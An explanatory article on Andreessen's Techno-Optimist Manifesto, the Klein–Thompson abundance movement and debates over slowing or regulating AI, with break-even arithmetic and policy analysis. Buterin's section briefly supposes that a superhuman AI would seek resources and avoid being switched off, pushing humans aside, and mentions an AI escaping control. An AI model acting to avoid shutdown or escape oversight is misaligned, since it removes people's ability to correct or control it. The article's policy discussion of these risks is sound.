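# Techno-optimism, the abundance movement and AI, 2023 to 2025

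## Andreessen's manifesto and the case against slowing AI

Techno-optimism is the view that technology is the main source of human welfare and that societies should advance it quickly. In the United States of the 2020s it also became a political position, largely through the writing of Marc Andreessen, who co-created Mosaic, one of the first web browsers, and later co-founded Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm whose investments include AI companies. He published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" in October 2023. In March 2025 the journalists Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson published *Abundance*, a liberal case that the country builds and invents too little. Both camps complain of stagnation but differ over what government should do about it. This disagreement emerged in AI policy, first over whether to regulate the technology and then over how fast to build the data centers and power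 supply it needs.

### Background, 2019 to 2023

In a July 2019 article in *The Atlantic*, Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, and the economist Tyler Cowen called for a new field of "progress studies". They wanted researchers to find out why some places and periods advanced much faster than others, and to put the answers to use.

The pandemic gave the complaint a larger audience. In *It's Time to Build* (2020), Andreessen wrote that every Western institution had failed to prepare, and he blamed a general unwillingness to build rather than any one party or government. He also challenged defenders of the public sector to prove their model by building better hospitals, schools and housing. The technology blogger John Gruber (2020) found the essay inspiring.

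Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, began in 2022 among anonymous Twitter accounts. Its adherents want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible and oppose AI safety regulation. The name is a jab at effective altruism, a charitable movement with many members who worry that AI could kill everyone.

Andreessen made the same case in June 2023 in "Why AI Will Save the World". Andreessen (2023) wrote that people own and control AI "like any other technology", and dismissed killer robots as something from the movies. He called the fear of AI a moral panic. As SiliconANGLE (2023) explained, he sorted the people behind it into "Baptists", who believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who exploit it. The labels come from Prohibition, when Baptists wanted alcohol banned and bootleggers got rich from the ban.

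### The argument of the manifesto

*The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on October 16, 2023, runs to about 5,200 words, mostly in very short paragraphs, and repeats the phrase "We believe" more than a hundred times. It makes a step-by-step argument that starts from growth. Andreessen writes that a society that stops growing turns to fighting over what it already has and eventually collapses. He argues that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources, or better technology. Because developed countries are losing population and resource use runs into physical and political limits, he concludes that technology is the only lasting source.

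Economists would dispute this list more than the conclusion. It leaves out capital, the stock of machines and buildings, which accounted for much of the growth in every country that industrialized. But in Robert Solow's 1956 model, the standard model of growth, each added machine yields less than the one before, and only technical progress can keep output per person rising indefinitely. Andreessen's suggestion that world population "may already be shrinking" is wrong. The United Nations expects it to grow until the 2080s.

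In Andreessen's view, markets determine which technology people build. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that knowledge of what people want and can make is spread among millions of buyers and sellers. Prices convey this knowledge between them, and no central planner could collect it. High prices attract entrepreneurs, whose competition brings prices down. He also argues that technology raises wages by making workers more productive, and that jobs will not run out because human wants have no limit. He rejects a universal basic income because he believes people are meant to be useful, but accepts that markets should fund a welfare system that protects the vulnerable.

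Andreessen bases much of his moral argument here on the economist William Nordhaus, who he says showed that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it creates, with the other 98% going to everyone else. He concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of about 50 to 1. Nordhaus's estimate, from a 2004 paper, is an average for the American economy between 1948 and 2001. It is good evidence that inventors as a group did not keep most of the gains, but it cannot show whether a particular new technology does more good than harm, because a technology with small private profits and large damage to bystanders would be consistent with the same average.

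Andreessen calls the combination of technology and markets the techno-capital machine, a phrase he takes from the British philosopher Nick Land. He argues that cheaper goods free up money, which creates demand for new goods, and that inventions lead to further inventions. He wants people to drive this spiral deliberately, which he calls accelerationism. He openly draws on the e/acc movement. 404 Media pointed out that he had "e/acc" in his Twitter name and linked to two of the movement's anonymous leaders, whom the manifesto also lists among its "patron saints".

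The spiral runs on two resources, intelligence and energy. AI supplies more intelligence, which leads to better ways of producing energy. Andreessen calls nuclear fission a "silver bullet" for virtually unlimited power without emissions. He writes that President Nixon called in 1973 for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, and that the country could still decide to build them. He does not discuss what they would cost. He would first raise everyone on Earth to the American level of energy use, then multiply that level by 1,000.

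The average American uses energy at a rate of a little over 9 kilowatts, counting fuel as well as electricity. Eight billion people living that way would use about 75 terawatts, nearly four times what the world uses now. A thousandfold increase on top of that would be about 75,000 terawatts, more than half of all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat, so reactors producing that much would make the planet unlivable even without emitting any carbon. Andreessen also wants humanity to settle other planets, and perhaps much of the energy would go there, but the figure is still easier to take as a statement of direction than as a plan.

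The last step in Andreessen's argument is to measure abundance by how far prices fall. He argues that if intelligence and energy both become "too cheap to meter", physical goods will end up costing about as much as pencils, and that society should push as many prices as possible effectively to zero. This is plausible for goods whose cost comes mainly from design, labor and power. It is much less plausible for a house in San Francisco, where land and permission to build make up a large part of the price. Andreessen knew this in 2020, when housing was one of his main examples of what the country had stopped building, but the manifesto does not mention it.

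### The enemies

Near the end of the manifesto, Andreessen lists its enemies, which he describes as "not bad people – but rather bad ideas". He says these ideas have fed a demoralization campaign lasting six decades. He gives a dozen names for the campaign, including "sustainability", "tech ethics", "risk management", "trust and safety" (the usual term for the teams that police abuse on internet platforms) and "existential risk" (the possibility that something destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). He also counts bureaucracy, monopolies, regulatory capture (where an industry gains control of its regulator), central planning and credentialed experts among the enemies.

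Andreessen reserves his harshest criticism for the precautionary principle, the rule that society should restrict an activity until someone shows it to be safe enough. He claims that it was invented to stop civilian nuclear power and would have prevented nearly all progress since people first used fire. The history is doubtful, since the principle is more commonly traced to West German environmental policy of the 1970s. His complaint about nuclear power has more merit. A rule that counts the harm a technology might do, but ignores the harm from doing without it, will favor whatever is already in use, including coal.

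Andreessen calls this "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy" and denies being a utopian. *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials* (Meyer, 2023) rejects both claims. The timing supports Meyer on the politics. *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (Axios, 2023) reported that Andreessen had the ear of Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, and was due at Schumer's forum on AI eight days after the manifesto was published. His firm also had money at stake and later lobbied over AI rules. By the logic of his own June essay, an investor who profits from a lack of regulation deserves as much suspicion as a bootlegger who profits from regulation. That is a reason to check his argument closely, but it doesn't settle whether the argument is sound.

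### The claim that slowing AI is murder

In the manifesto's most quoted lines, Andreessen writes that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that deaths a blocked AI would have prevented are "a form of murder". He was arguing against a live proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. In March 2023 it had published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months.

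Andreessen asserts the claim in two sentences and gives no derivation. To reach the conclusion he needs something like the following premises:

1. AI would save lives that people will otherwise lose.
2. Slowing AI postpones this, so some people die who would have lived.
3. Letting someone die, when one could have prevented it, is morally equal to killing.
4. The delay has no benefit large enough to offset those deaths.

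Premise 1 is the easiest to grant. Andreessen's examples are car crashes, pandemics, friendly fire in war and all of medicine, and a technology that speeds up research would very likely save some lives. However, he gives no numbers or dates, and the premise has to hold for net lives saved, after subtracting any lives lost to AI, for instance when it helps someone make a weapon.

How far premise 2 holds depends on what slows down. If training of the largest models halted, hospitals could still use the models they already have, and small specialized systems that read scans or predict protein shapes could carry on as before. New drugs also have to pass years of clinical trials, and where the trials are the bottleneck, a year's delay in AI may delay treatment by much less than a year. But if each generation of AI helps to build the next, a year lost early could delay later advances by more than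 a year.

Philosophers have disputed premise 3 for half a century. James Rachels defended a version of it in 1975 by comparing two men. One drowns his young cousin in the bath to get an inheritance. The other plans to do the same, but the boy slips and hits his head, and the man stands by while he drowns. Rachels thought the second man no better than the first, and many readers agree. But both men are malicious. If letting someone die is murder even without malice, then a person who buys a vacation when the money could have bought mosquito nets is a murderer, and so are a venture capitalist who backs a photo app instead of a vaccine and nearly everyone else in a rich country. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the manifesto, which quotes Adam Smith on the butcher, the brewer and the baker to defend self-interest.

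A narrower premise would make Andreessen's argument stronger. He is talking about AI that somebody stopped, and stopping a rescue is worse than failing to attempt one. A man who holds back a lifeguard while a swimmer drowns comes close to killing the swimmer. But he may have an excuse if the lifeguard was about to drive a boat through a crowd of other bathers. Whether he did wrong depends on how likely the collision was and how many people it would have killed. Premise 4 addresses this question, and the rest of the argument depends on it.

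### What a delay would have to achieve

The people who want to slow AI down believe that the delay has an enormous benefit, because it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone. Simple arithmetic shows how large this effect must be. A delay costs the number of deaths AI would have prevented each year, multiplied by the length of the delay in years. In expectation it saves the reduction in the probability of everyone's death, multiplied by the number of people alive. The two sides balance when

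reduction in probability = (deaths prevented per year × years of delay) ÷ people alive.

Suppose, for illustration, that AI would prevent 1 million deaths a year and that 8 billion people are alive. A one-year delay would then prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by 1 million ÷ 8 billion, which is 0.0125 percentage points, or 1 in 8,000. The other rows of this table are also illustrative.

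| Deaths AI would prevent each year | Reduction in risk at which a one-year delay breaks even |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.00125 percentage points (1 in 80,000) |
| 1 million | 0.0125 percentage points (1 in 8,000) |
| 10 million | 0.125 percentage points (1 in 800) |
| 60 million, about all deaths in the world | 0.75 percentage points (1 in 133) |

These thresholds are low for anyone who takes the danger seriously. In the 1-million case, someone who puts the total risk at 10% needs the year's delay to remove only one eight-hundredth of it. For someone who puts the total risk below 0.0125%, a year's delay would not be worthwhile even if it removed the risk completely. Andreessen, who compares the danger to a movie plot, is presumably in this second group. His premise 4 therefore rests on his forecast of what AI will do, and calling delay murder is not evidence for that forecast.

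The sum counts every death equally, and other ways of counting change the threshold. Counting years of life lowers it, because many of the people whom better medicine would save are old, whereas extinction would also kill every child. A cure for aging would raise it again. Counting future generations lowers it almost to zero. In his 2003 essay "Astronomical Waste", the philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated that, for a utilitarian, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years. Some supporters of acceleration refuse to give this kind of weight to people who may never exist, and the example above does not depend on doing so.

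Accelerationists have a better answer if they accept the arithmetic but dispute the assumption that a delay lowers the risk. A delay may not lower it, and may even raise it. If only careful countries and companies slow down, others will take the lead, and Andreessen warns in the manifesto that technologically weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals". Researchers may also need to work with powerful systems to learn how to make them safe, in which case a pause would stop safety work too. Chips would keep improving during a pause, so progress could jump suddenly when it resumed. AI might also reduce other dangers, such as pandemics, which a delay would leave in place for longer.

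Each of these is possible, and nobody has measured how they compare with the benefits of extra time, so the conclusion depends on small differences in judgment. Suppose again that a year's delay either lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points or raises it by the same amount. A person who thinks the good outcome is 60% likely expects a net reduction of 0.02 points, which is above the 0.0125 needed to justify the delay. At 55%, the expected reduction is 0.01 points, which is too small. With numbers this close, confidence in either direction is hard to justify, and an accusation of murder is even harder to justify. The details of a proposed delay matter more than the principle. A pause that all the leading countries observe, and that researchers spend on safety, is much more likely to lower the risk than one that a single cautious company imposes on itself.

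### Two friendly replies

Several of the manifesto's critics, including Ezra Klein, rejected its picture of society. Others liked that picture but objected to the part about AI. In his book *On the Edge* (2024), the statistician and election forecaster Nate Silver accepted 84% of the manifesto's roughly 108 statements, or about 91, and found the rest exaggerated. He also objected to accelerationism where existential risk from AI is concerned. His tally counts the line about murder the same as the line about Coca-Cola tasting the same for rich and poor, so a reader can agree with most of the manifesto and still oppose the policy Andreessen most wanted.

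Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, responded at greater length in "My techno-optimism" in November 2023. He agrees with Andreessen on a great deal. He notes that life expectancy rose so much over the past century that even the world wars appear only as dips on the chart, and he argues that delaying such progress by ten years would do enormous harm. He thinks American drug regulators are far too slow, and he complains that medical ethics treats 20 deaths in an experiment as a tragedy and 200,000 deaths from a delayed treatment as a statistic. He therefore accepts premises 1 and 2, at least for medicine.

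Buterin disagrees with the manifesto about what steers technology. He agrees that new inventions often repair the damage done by older ones, but argues that people had to make this happen. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol. Solar panels became cheap after decades in which concern about the climate led engineers, companies and public funders to work on them. Profit alone would not have led technology in these directions. He also argues that AI may be a different kind of thing from earlier inventions, because it could become a mind more capable than ours. Such a system would achieve almost any goal better if it had more resources and nobody could switch it off, which gives it a reason to push humans aside even if nobody built it to be hostile.

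He also distrusts the usual remedy of licensing schemes and international AI projects, because they concentrate power in a few hands. AI could make that power permanent by removing the need for soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. In nine small online polls, he asked whether people would rather see advanced AI delayed for ten years or monopolized by one group. The majority chose delay every time, whether the proposed monopolist was a company, a government or an international body. His followers are not a representative sample of the public.

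Buterin's alternative is "d/acc", where the d stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic or differential. He wants developers to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. In biology these include rapid vaccines, cheap tests and cleaner indoor air. In computing they include better-secured devices and cryptographic proofs that let a person show, for example, that she is a citizen of a country without revealing her identity. He also includes supplies and infrastructure that can survive a war, and tools such as Community Notes, the Twitter system that attaches corrections to posts when users of opposing politics agree on them. The proposal bears directly on premise 4 because Andreessen offers a choice between going fast and going slow, and Buterin adds a way to lower the risk while most research continues.

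Buterin's argument is weakest on superintelligent AI, as he partly concedes. Smog and the ozone hole took decades to do their damage, which left time to respond, but people might not get a second chance to control an AI that escaped. AI may also inherently favor attackers, because it is easier to train a system to manipulate people, where success is simple to measure, than to train one to protect them from manipulation. In the long term, Buterin proposes connecting human brains to computers closely enough that people can keep up with AI, but no one knows whether this could be done in time.

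Accelerationists and people worried about AI nevertheless both praised the essay, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and interviews researchers. The startup investor Entrepreneur First also set up a program for founders of companies that build defensive technology. In January 2025 Buterin restated his objection to slowing down. Bitcoinist reported his view that halting research outright would impose huge costs and fail to stop rogue actors. But *Vitalik's new article* (Buterin, 2025) also described a fallback in case legal liability for AI harms proved too weak. Controls built into industrial-scale AI hardware would make it possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90% or more for a year or two at a critical moment.

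## The liberal case for abundance and the place of AI in it

### Klein's answer to the manifesto

Ezra Klein, a columnist at *The New York Times*, answered the manifesto ten days after Andreessen published it. *Ezra Klein on Andreesen's Reactionary Futurism* (2023), a blog post from the same day, reproduces long passages of his column. Klein called Andreessen's outlook "reactionary futurism" because it joins a reactionary's disgust with modern society to a futurist's hopes for the next one. He shared some of Andreessen's complaints. He thought regulators had been too heavy-handed with nuclear power, but noted that plants have run into similar trouble in countries with very different rules. He also wrote that the left has a dysfunctional relationship with individual achievement.

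Klein's main factual objection was that Andreessen ignored the advances in solar, wind and batteries, which owe a great deal to public policy. Klein suspected that Andreessen left them out because their success makes heroes of the people he counts as enemies. Nobody can verify that motive, but the omission weakens the manifesto by its own standard, because Andreessen measures abundance by how far prices fall, and few energy prices have fallen as far as that of solar power.

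Klein also rejected the contempt for institutions. He predicted that so much scorn would turn people against growth and so delay the future Andreessen wants.

### From a pandemic essay to a book

The two men had started from the same complaint. In April 2020 Klein responded to "It's Time to Build" by agreeing that the country had stopped building. He blamed veto points, the stages in a decision at which someone can stop or delay a project. In September 2021 he called his position supply-side progressivism, a liberal politics that increases the supply of essential goods as well as subsidizing their purchase. He wanted progressives "to take innovation as seriously as they take affordability". The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, quotes that line disapprovingly in *Too Big to Fail*.

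Derek Thompson, then a writer at *The Atlantic*, coined the phrase "abundance agenda" in January 2022, when Americans were struggling to find COVID tests. He saw similar shortages in housing, medicine and clean energy. The agenda is to raise supply by removing obstacles and making government more capable.

In *Abundance*, Klein and Thompson (2025) argue that American politics split supply and demand between the parties. Republicans claimed supply, which for them meant cutting taxes and regulations. Democrats limited themselves to demand, giving people money or vouchers to buy what the market already produced. Klein and Thompson support those programs but complain that Democrats rarely asked whether there was enough to buy.

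### What happens when government subsidizes a scarce good

If a city has too few homes and the government helps people pay rent, tenants bid against each other with the government's money and landlords collect it. How much landlords collect depends on how easily builders can add homes. For a small subsidy that every renter receives, the standard textbook result is

landlords' share = response of demand ÷ (response of demand + response of supply),

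where each response is the percentage by which the quantity changes when rent changes by 1%. Suppose the subsidy is $300 a month and that a 1% rise in rent makes people want 0.5% less housing.

| Extra housing that a 1% rise in rent brings | Rise in monthly rent | What the renter keeps |
|---|---|---|
| None | $300 | $0 |
| 0.5% | $150 | $150 |
| 2% | $60 | $240 |

The same $300 is worthless to renters in the first city and mostly useful in the third. If only some renters receive it, the others pay the higher rent without help.

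Housing is the book's main example. Klein and Thompson report that the median home cost 2.2 times the average annual income in 1950 and 6 times in 2020. For someone earning $70,000, that is the difference between a $154,000 house and a $420,000 one. Scarcity does not explain the whole increase, because the typical new house more than doubled in size over those decades and mortgages were cheap in 2020.

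Comparisons between places are better evidence. The United States has about 425 homes per 1,000 people, while Germany and Japan have about 500 and France and Italy have nearly 600. The average home in Cleveland sells for about $115,000, and the median home in San Francisco sells for $1.3 million. More people want to live in San Francisco, but a price that high should also attract many builders, and something is stopping them. In the Austin area, where approval is much easier to get, builders received permits for 18 new homes per 1,000 residents in 2022.

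The book also uses work by the economists Peter Ganong and Daniel Shoag to show how expensive housing hurts low-paid workers. Janitors and lawyers both used to be better off after moving from the Deep South to New York. Lawyers still are, but housing there came to take more than half of a janitor's pay. From 1880 to 1980, the income gap between poor and rich states narrowed every year, partly because poor people moved to rich places. This narrowing has now almost stopped.

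The figures for college and health care are less persuasive. Tuition and fees at public colleges rose from $394 in 1970 to $11,310 in 2023, a 29-fold increase before adjusting for inflation and less than fourfold after. Some of the real increase would have happened even without obstacles to supply. The economist William Baumol observed in the 1960s that teaching and nursing take about as many hours as they ever did, while pay in those jobs has to keep up with pay in industries where machines do more of the work. The prices of education and health care therefore rise faster than others.

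### Old rules and new projects

Klein and Thompson think the obstacles began as a reasonable response to pollution. The building boom after the Second World War produced houses and highways, but it also polluted the air and water. Congress and the states responded with environmental laws, which worked. But the laws also gave opponents ways to delay almost any large project, including the solar farms and power lines needed to stop burning coal. A review of a solar farm will identify the damage to the land under it, but the people who would breathe less coal smoke are spread over several states and are unlikely to attend the hearing.

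A techno-optimist could agree with nearly everything up to this point. Klein and Thompson even list nearly the same sources of growth as Andreessen, but they disagree with him about what markets can do. They argue that markets cannot distinguish between wealth from burning coal and wealth from better batteries, and will not fund risky technologies whose benefits go mostly to the public. They say much of the remaining hope of avoiding catastrophic warming comes from the 89% fall in the cost of solar power over ten years.

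Klein and Thompson want a government that does more and obstructs less. Their model is Operation Warp Speed, the first Trump administration's COVID vaccine program. According to *Notes on Abundance*, a set of chapter notes by the computer scientist Gasarch, officials backed three kinds of vaccine without knowing which would work, paid companies in advance, promised to buy the results and sped up approval. Klein and Thompson contrast this with the law that subsidized American chip factories, to which Democrats attached goals on hiring, unions and the environment. They call this habit "everything-bagel liberalism". Each goal is reasonable, but together they raise the cost of the factory.

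### AI in the book

AI appears on the third page of Klein and Thompson's *Abundance*, in a scene set in 2050. A family is leaving for another long weekend, because AI, labor rights and economic reforms have reduced poverty and shortened the workweek. Most people finish what used to be a week's work in a few days, for the same pay. AI's profits are shared, Klein and Thompson write, because it was built on people's collective knowledge.

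This scene requires only modest productivity growth. To do five days' work in three, people would have to produce two-thirds more per hour, which takes growth of about 2% a year from 2025 to 2050. American productivity has grown at roughly that rate since the Second World War, but the standard workweek has stayed near 40 hours. Workers either took the gains as income or did not receive them. The shorter week in the scene therefore depends more on the labor rights and reforms than on AI, and the scene does not specify whether the gains would be shared through taxes, public ownership or stronger unions. Andreessen expects markets to spread the gains without any such arrangement.

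AI plays a small part elsewhere. Klein and Thompson include AI tutors for children who learn differently in a list of things still to invent. They also use the AI industry to show why cities matter. Its computers can be anywhere, yet its leading companies outside China are clustered within a few miles of each other in California, except for DeepMind in London. In Gasarch's summary, the chapter on deployment says that AI uses a great deal of energy, so the country needs more clean power soon. This treats AI's demand as one more reason to build, but doesn't address who gets the power while it is still scarce.

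### Klein's argument about absorbing what AI produces

Klein had worried about the pace of AI since at least March 2023, when he wrote in a column that people would have to either adapt faster or make an enforceable decision to slow AI down, and that even doing both might not be enough. In two conversations in March 2025, he connected this worry to abundance.

On his own podcast that month he interviewed Ben Buchanan, the Biden White House's former adviser on AI. Klein said people in AI laboratories and in government kept telling him that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any mental work a person can, was two or three years away. Buchanan also expected it soon, quite likely during Donald Trump's term. When Klein pressed him on what the government would do for workers who lost their jobs to AGI, Buchanan had no detailed plan.

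Three days after that episode came out, Klein recorded an interview with Tyler Cowen, the economist who helped start progress studies. In *Ezra Klein on the Abundance Agenda* (2025), an episode of Conversations with Tyler, Cowen asked how the federal government should prepare for AGI and suggested layoffs were an early step. Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency was then dismissing federal workers, and some of its defenders described this as preparation for AI. Klein replied that a government has to decide what it wants AI to do before it can know which staff it needs.

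Klein's example was drug development, where he expected AI to design many more promising molecules within five to ten years. Testing them takes laboratory animals, human volunteers and officials who judge the results. Klein recalled talking to researchers who hoped to make a vaccine against all coronaviruses and who spent much of their time looking for monkeys. He argued that the first effect of AI will be to produce far more of something, which will overwhelm the next stage of the process, and that some agencies would then need to expand. He made the same point about energy, where new materials and better designs would increase the number of projects waiting for permits.

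Suppose a country can put 100 drugs a year through trials, and 10 of them work. If AI supplies ten times as many candidates of the same quality, the country still gets 10 new drugs. If AI instead makes each candidate twice as likely to work, it gets 20 without adding a single trial. Klein expects better molecules as well as more of them, so part of the benefit would arrive even if government did nothing, but the rest would require government action. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* compares this to housing, where an architect can use AI to draw a better floor plan and still not get permission to build. Even with perfect regulators, trials would take time because side effects take time to appear.

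Cowen accepted that the drug regulator might need more people but wanted to take them from elsewhere. He argued that gentle reform will never undo half a century of accumulated rules, so it is better to cut now and let later administrations rehire where they must. He imagined a foreign aid agency using AGI and 350 employees to give away more money than before. Klein could imagine it too, but replied that someone still has to vaccinate people, and that a government could already run a leaner agency if it knew what it wanted from foreign aid.

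Klein has the stronger argument about timing. The administration had just dismissed nuclear safety staff and then tried to get them back, and no AI was ready to do their work. Cowen is right that reform had failed for decades, and Klein conceded much of this, calling the civil service rules archaic and wanting managers to be able to hire, fire and reorganize much more easily. Both would move staff to wherever AI creates a backlog, but Klein would wait until the backlog appears.

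Neither Klein nor Thompson has since promoted AI uncritically. In October 2025 Klein interviewed Eliezer Yudkowsky, who believes that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Thompson has written that AI may be making it harder for new graduates to find work, and that spending on it looks like a bubble.

### The varieties of abundance

The book gave its name to a movement with very different members. Steven Teles, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University and a senior fellow at the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, classified them in a 2025 essay for the center. He argues that they all want to solve problems by increasing supply. In their view, established interests such as homeowners and licensed professions rig the rules against newcomers, and government has lost state capacity, the ability to carry out its decisions. But they disagree about what the country should have more of.

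| Variety | What its supporters want | How they would get it |
|---|---|---|
| Red Plenty | Public housing, transit and power | State investment and union labor |
| Cascadian | A very fast switch to clean energy and dense cities | Green industrial policy and fewer local vetoes |
| Liberal | Housing, infrastructure and science | Markets along with a reformed, ambitious government |
| Moderate | Homes for families, cheap energy and public order | A more centrist Democratic Party |
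| Dark | Growth and very plentiful energy | Profit-seeking builders and a fight against the left's institutions |

Teles puts Klein and Thompson in the liberal group. He describes his groups as ideal types and partly as predictions, so few people fit one exactly. The groups still show why the movement has no single view of AI. Supporters of Red Plenty might use AI to plan an economy, which would answer Hayek's objection to central planning, while libertarians would want it as a product of free markets.

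### The conference, the donors and the AI industry

Organizers held the movement's first large conference in Washington in October 2024 and a second, Abundance 2025, in September 2025. Klein and Thompson headlined the second with Spencer Cox, the Republican governor of Utah. Other speakers included Dean Ball, who helped write President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia's director of infrastructure policy. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, published in early 2026, found that the conference had about as much programming on AI as on housing. Its sponsors included Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose funders include Andreessen's firm, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia.

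The article alleges that a movement known for housing has become an ally of the AI industry, which provides much of its funding. The Revolving Door Project, which tracks corporate influence over government, has made similar complaints about the movement's donors. The AI Now Institute more narrowly accuses technology companies of using the language of abundance to get public subsidies and scarce energy. That could be true even if the companies had given no money to abundance advocates.

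The New Republic mistakenly states that Patrick Collison of Stripe gave half of the largest fund, Open Philanthropy's $120 million for abundance. Berger and Reid (2025), in *Announcing Our New $120M Abundance And Growth Fund*, attribute $60 million to Good Ventures and the matching money to other private funders. They thank Collison for a contribution but give no amount. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, so its $60 million still comes from a technology fortune.

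But the donor is an unlikely backer for an industry front. Philanthropy News Digest's *Open Philanthropy launches $120 million fund to promote abundance* links Good Ventures to effective altruism, the movement that accelerationists chose their name to mock. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, also funds research on the dangers of advanced AI. However, Moskovitz was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic. The fund's three-year plans cover housing, permits, clinical trials and science funding, but not promoting AI. Open Philanthropy's housing grants began in 2015, well before the AI boom, and had reached almost $27 million.

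At Abundance 2025, Alex Trembath of the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank that favors technological solutions, answered the movement's critics. The New Republic quotes him as calling the movement "emergent" and "bottom-up", with people from many fields coming together without anyone organizing them. The magazine replies that a movement is not bottom-up just because think-tank staff, officials and investors found each other, and that in June 2024 the Niskanen Center had published a plan for building an "abundance faction". The magazine is right about most of the movement, but the campaign for more housing began with local activists in the San Francisco Bay Area and still has volunteers who attend planning meetings.

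Others deny that abundance has to involve AI. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 conference, recalled being asked for the movement's position on AI and answering, "We want nothing to do with that." The New Republic itself accepts that the ideas don't require enthusiasm for AI. Its best evidence for a connection is what the movement's organizations have chosen to work on. Inclusive Abundance, which coordinates many of them, named AI as one of five core policy areas in a report that left out public transit. The Abundance Institute, a nonprofit separate from Klein and Thompson, told the government in March 2025 that it strongly supported a policy of American dominance in AI.

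## Whether removing obstacles to building means removing AI rules

Klein and Thompson argue that reviews, hearings and lawsuits have made housing and clean energy scarce. Several abundance advocates concluded in 2025 that lawmakers should avoid doing the same to AI. Others, who had spent years fighting zoning boards, wrote AI safety laws. The two groups disagreed partly about what is wrong with zoning. AI rules deserve the same suspicion if any added procedure does more harm than good, but if zoning fails because it lets a few neighbors block useful projects over small harms, the lesson applies only to AI rules that work similarly.

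### The argument from zoning to AI

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, made the fullest case for applying the abundance movement's ideas to AI. In *How Applying Abundance Thinking to AI Could Help Humanity Flourish* (2025), he imagined a shortage of computer chips after China blockades Taiwan. In his scenario, Congress votes $750 billion for new factories but requires a board drawn from five agencies to approve each project unanimously, and by 2031 only $50 billion has been paid out.

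In a second essay, *From Paralysis to Progress*, Frazier explains how he thinks this happens. Taking part in a procedure takes time and money, so the people with the most at stake dominate it. Homeowners fill zoning hearings, while the families who might live in the new apartments stay away. Agencies often lack the staff to run what legislators design, and even a well-run review uses up resources that could have gone into the project. Some developers expect all this and never apply. Frazier therefore wants lawmakers to presume that AI procedures will cause paralysis, even when each rule looks harmless alone. His examples are audits in a New York bill, reports in a Colorado law and a new agency that Vermont considered.

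He is right that small obstacles add up. If a project has to pass 20 independent steps, each with a 3% chance of stopping it, it has a 46% chance of failing. But this reasoning applies only to veto points, and a duty to publish a report costs money without giving anyone the power to stop the project.

Frazier objects to a patchwork of state laws mainly because of the cost of complying with them. He notes that California and Utah have different rules on what companies must tell chatbot users. The legal work needed to comply with such rules costs a small company nearly as much as a large one.

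| Laws a company has to follow | Yearly cost | Share of a $10 million startup's revenue | Share of a $100 billion company's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| One state | $50,000 | 0.5% | 0.00005% |
| 50 states, nothing in common | $2.5 million | 25% | 0.0025% |
| 50 states, each further one adding $10,000 | $540,000 | 5.4% | 0.00054% |

The burden depends heavily on how much the laws overlap and whom they exempt. Laws on the most powerful models mostly don't apply to startups, but laws on chatbots or hiring software often do, and Frazier's argument is strongest for those laws. Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 against discrimination by AI in decisions such as hiring and lending, then postponed it in 2025 before it took effect.

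Frazier also argues that nobody will ever count the inventions that rules prevent. That is true, but it is also true of the disasters they prevent.

The Abundance Institute reached similar conclusions from a more libertarian starting point. Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy and a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, argues that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and defective products already cover much of the harm AI can cause, and that lawmakers should regulate harmful uses instead of models. Supporters of this view often cited the more than 1,000 AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025. Legislatures passed only about a tenth of them, and many of those only set up studies or governed the state's own use of AI, so the figure overstates the problem.

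Frazier wants government to play a role alongside the market. He proposes public computing centers, public banks of training data, and special zones with faster permits for the power that AI needs. He would also replace detailed procedures with measurable goals for safety and fairness. Such goals suit a hiring tool, whose errors an auditor can count, but they are much harder to apply to a rare catastrophe, because the first measurable outcome might be the catastrophe itself.

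### How AI safety differs from zoning

A new apartment building casts shade and brings traffic, which are harms people understand, and the affected neighbors can attend the hearing. If an AI system helped someone make a dangerous virus, most of the victims would never have dealt with the company that built it. A company that releases a dangerous model puts outsiders at risk, much as a town that blocks housing harms outsiders to keep its own streets quiet. The argument for taking power away from the zoning board therefore also supports some check on the AI company. Frazier's point about who dominates procedures applies to AI policy too. The industry has the most at stake and the most money, which is a reason to expect rules that are too weak.

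Lawsuits after the fact cannot fully replace such rules, for a reason the economist Steven Shavell set out in 1986. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so

the company's expected loss = chance of an accident × the smaller of the damage and the company's assets.

If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion of damage, the expected damage is $100 million. A company with $2 billion in assets can lose at most that, so its expected loss is only $2 million, and it has no financial reason to spend more than $2 million on prevention. The largest AI companies have far more to lose, but none could cover the damage from a pandemic.

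This shows that bystanders bear a cost, but not how large it is. If the chance in the example were 1 in 10 million, the expected damage would be $10,000, and an expensive safety rule would be a waste. Few people can say with confidence which figure is closer for a particular model. A government that can test models would narrow the range, and good testing could also clear harmless models quickly. Such expertise is a form of state capacity, which the abundance movement wants in every other field. The Institute for Progress, a think tank that also proposed the special zones Frazier supports, asked the Trump administration in 2025 to build this expertise.

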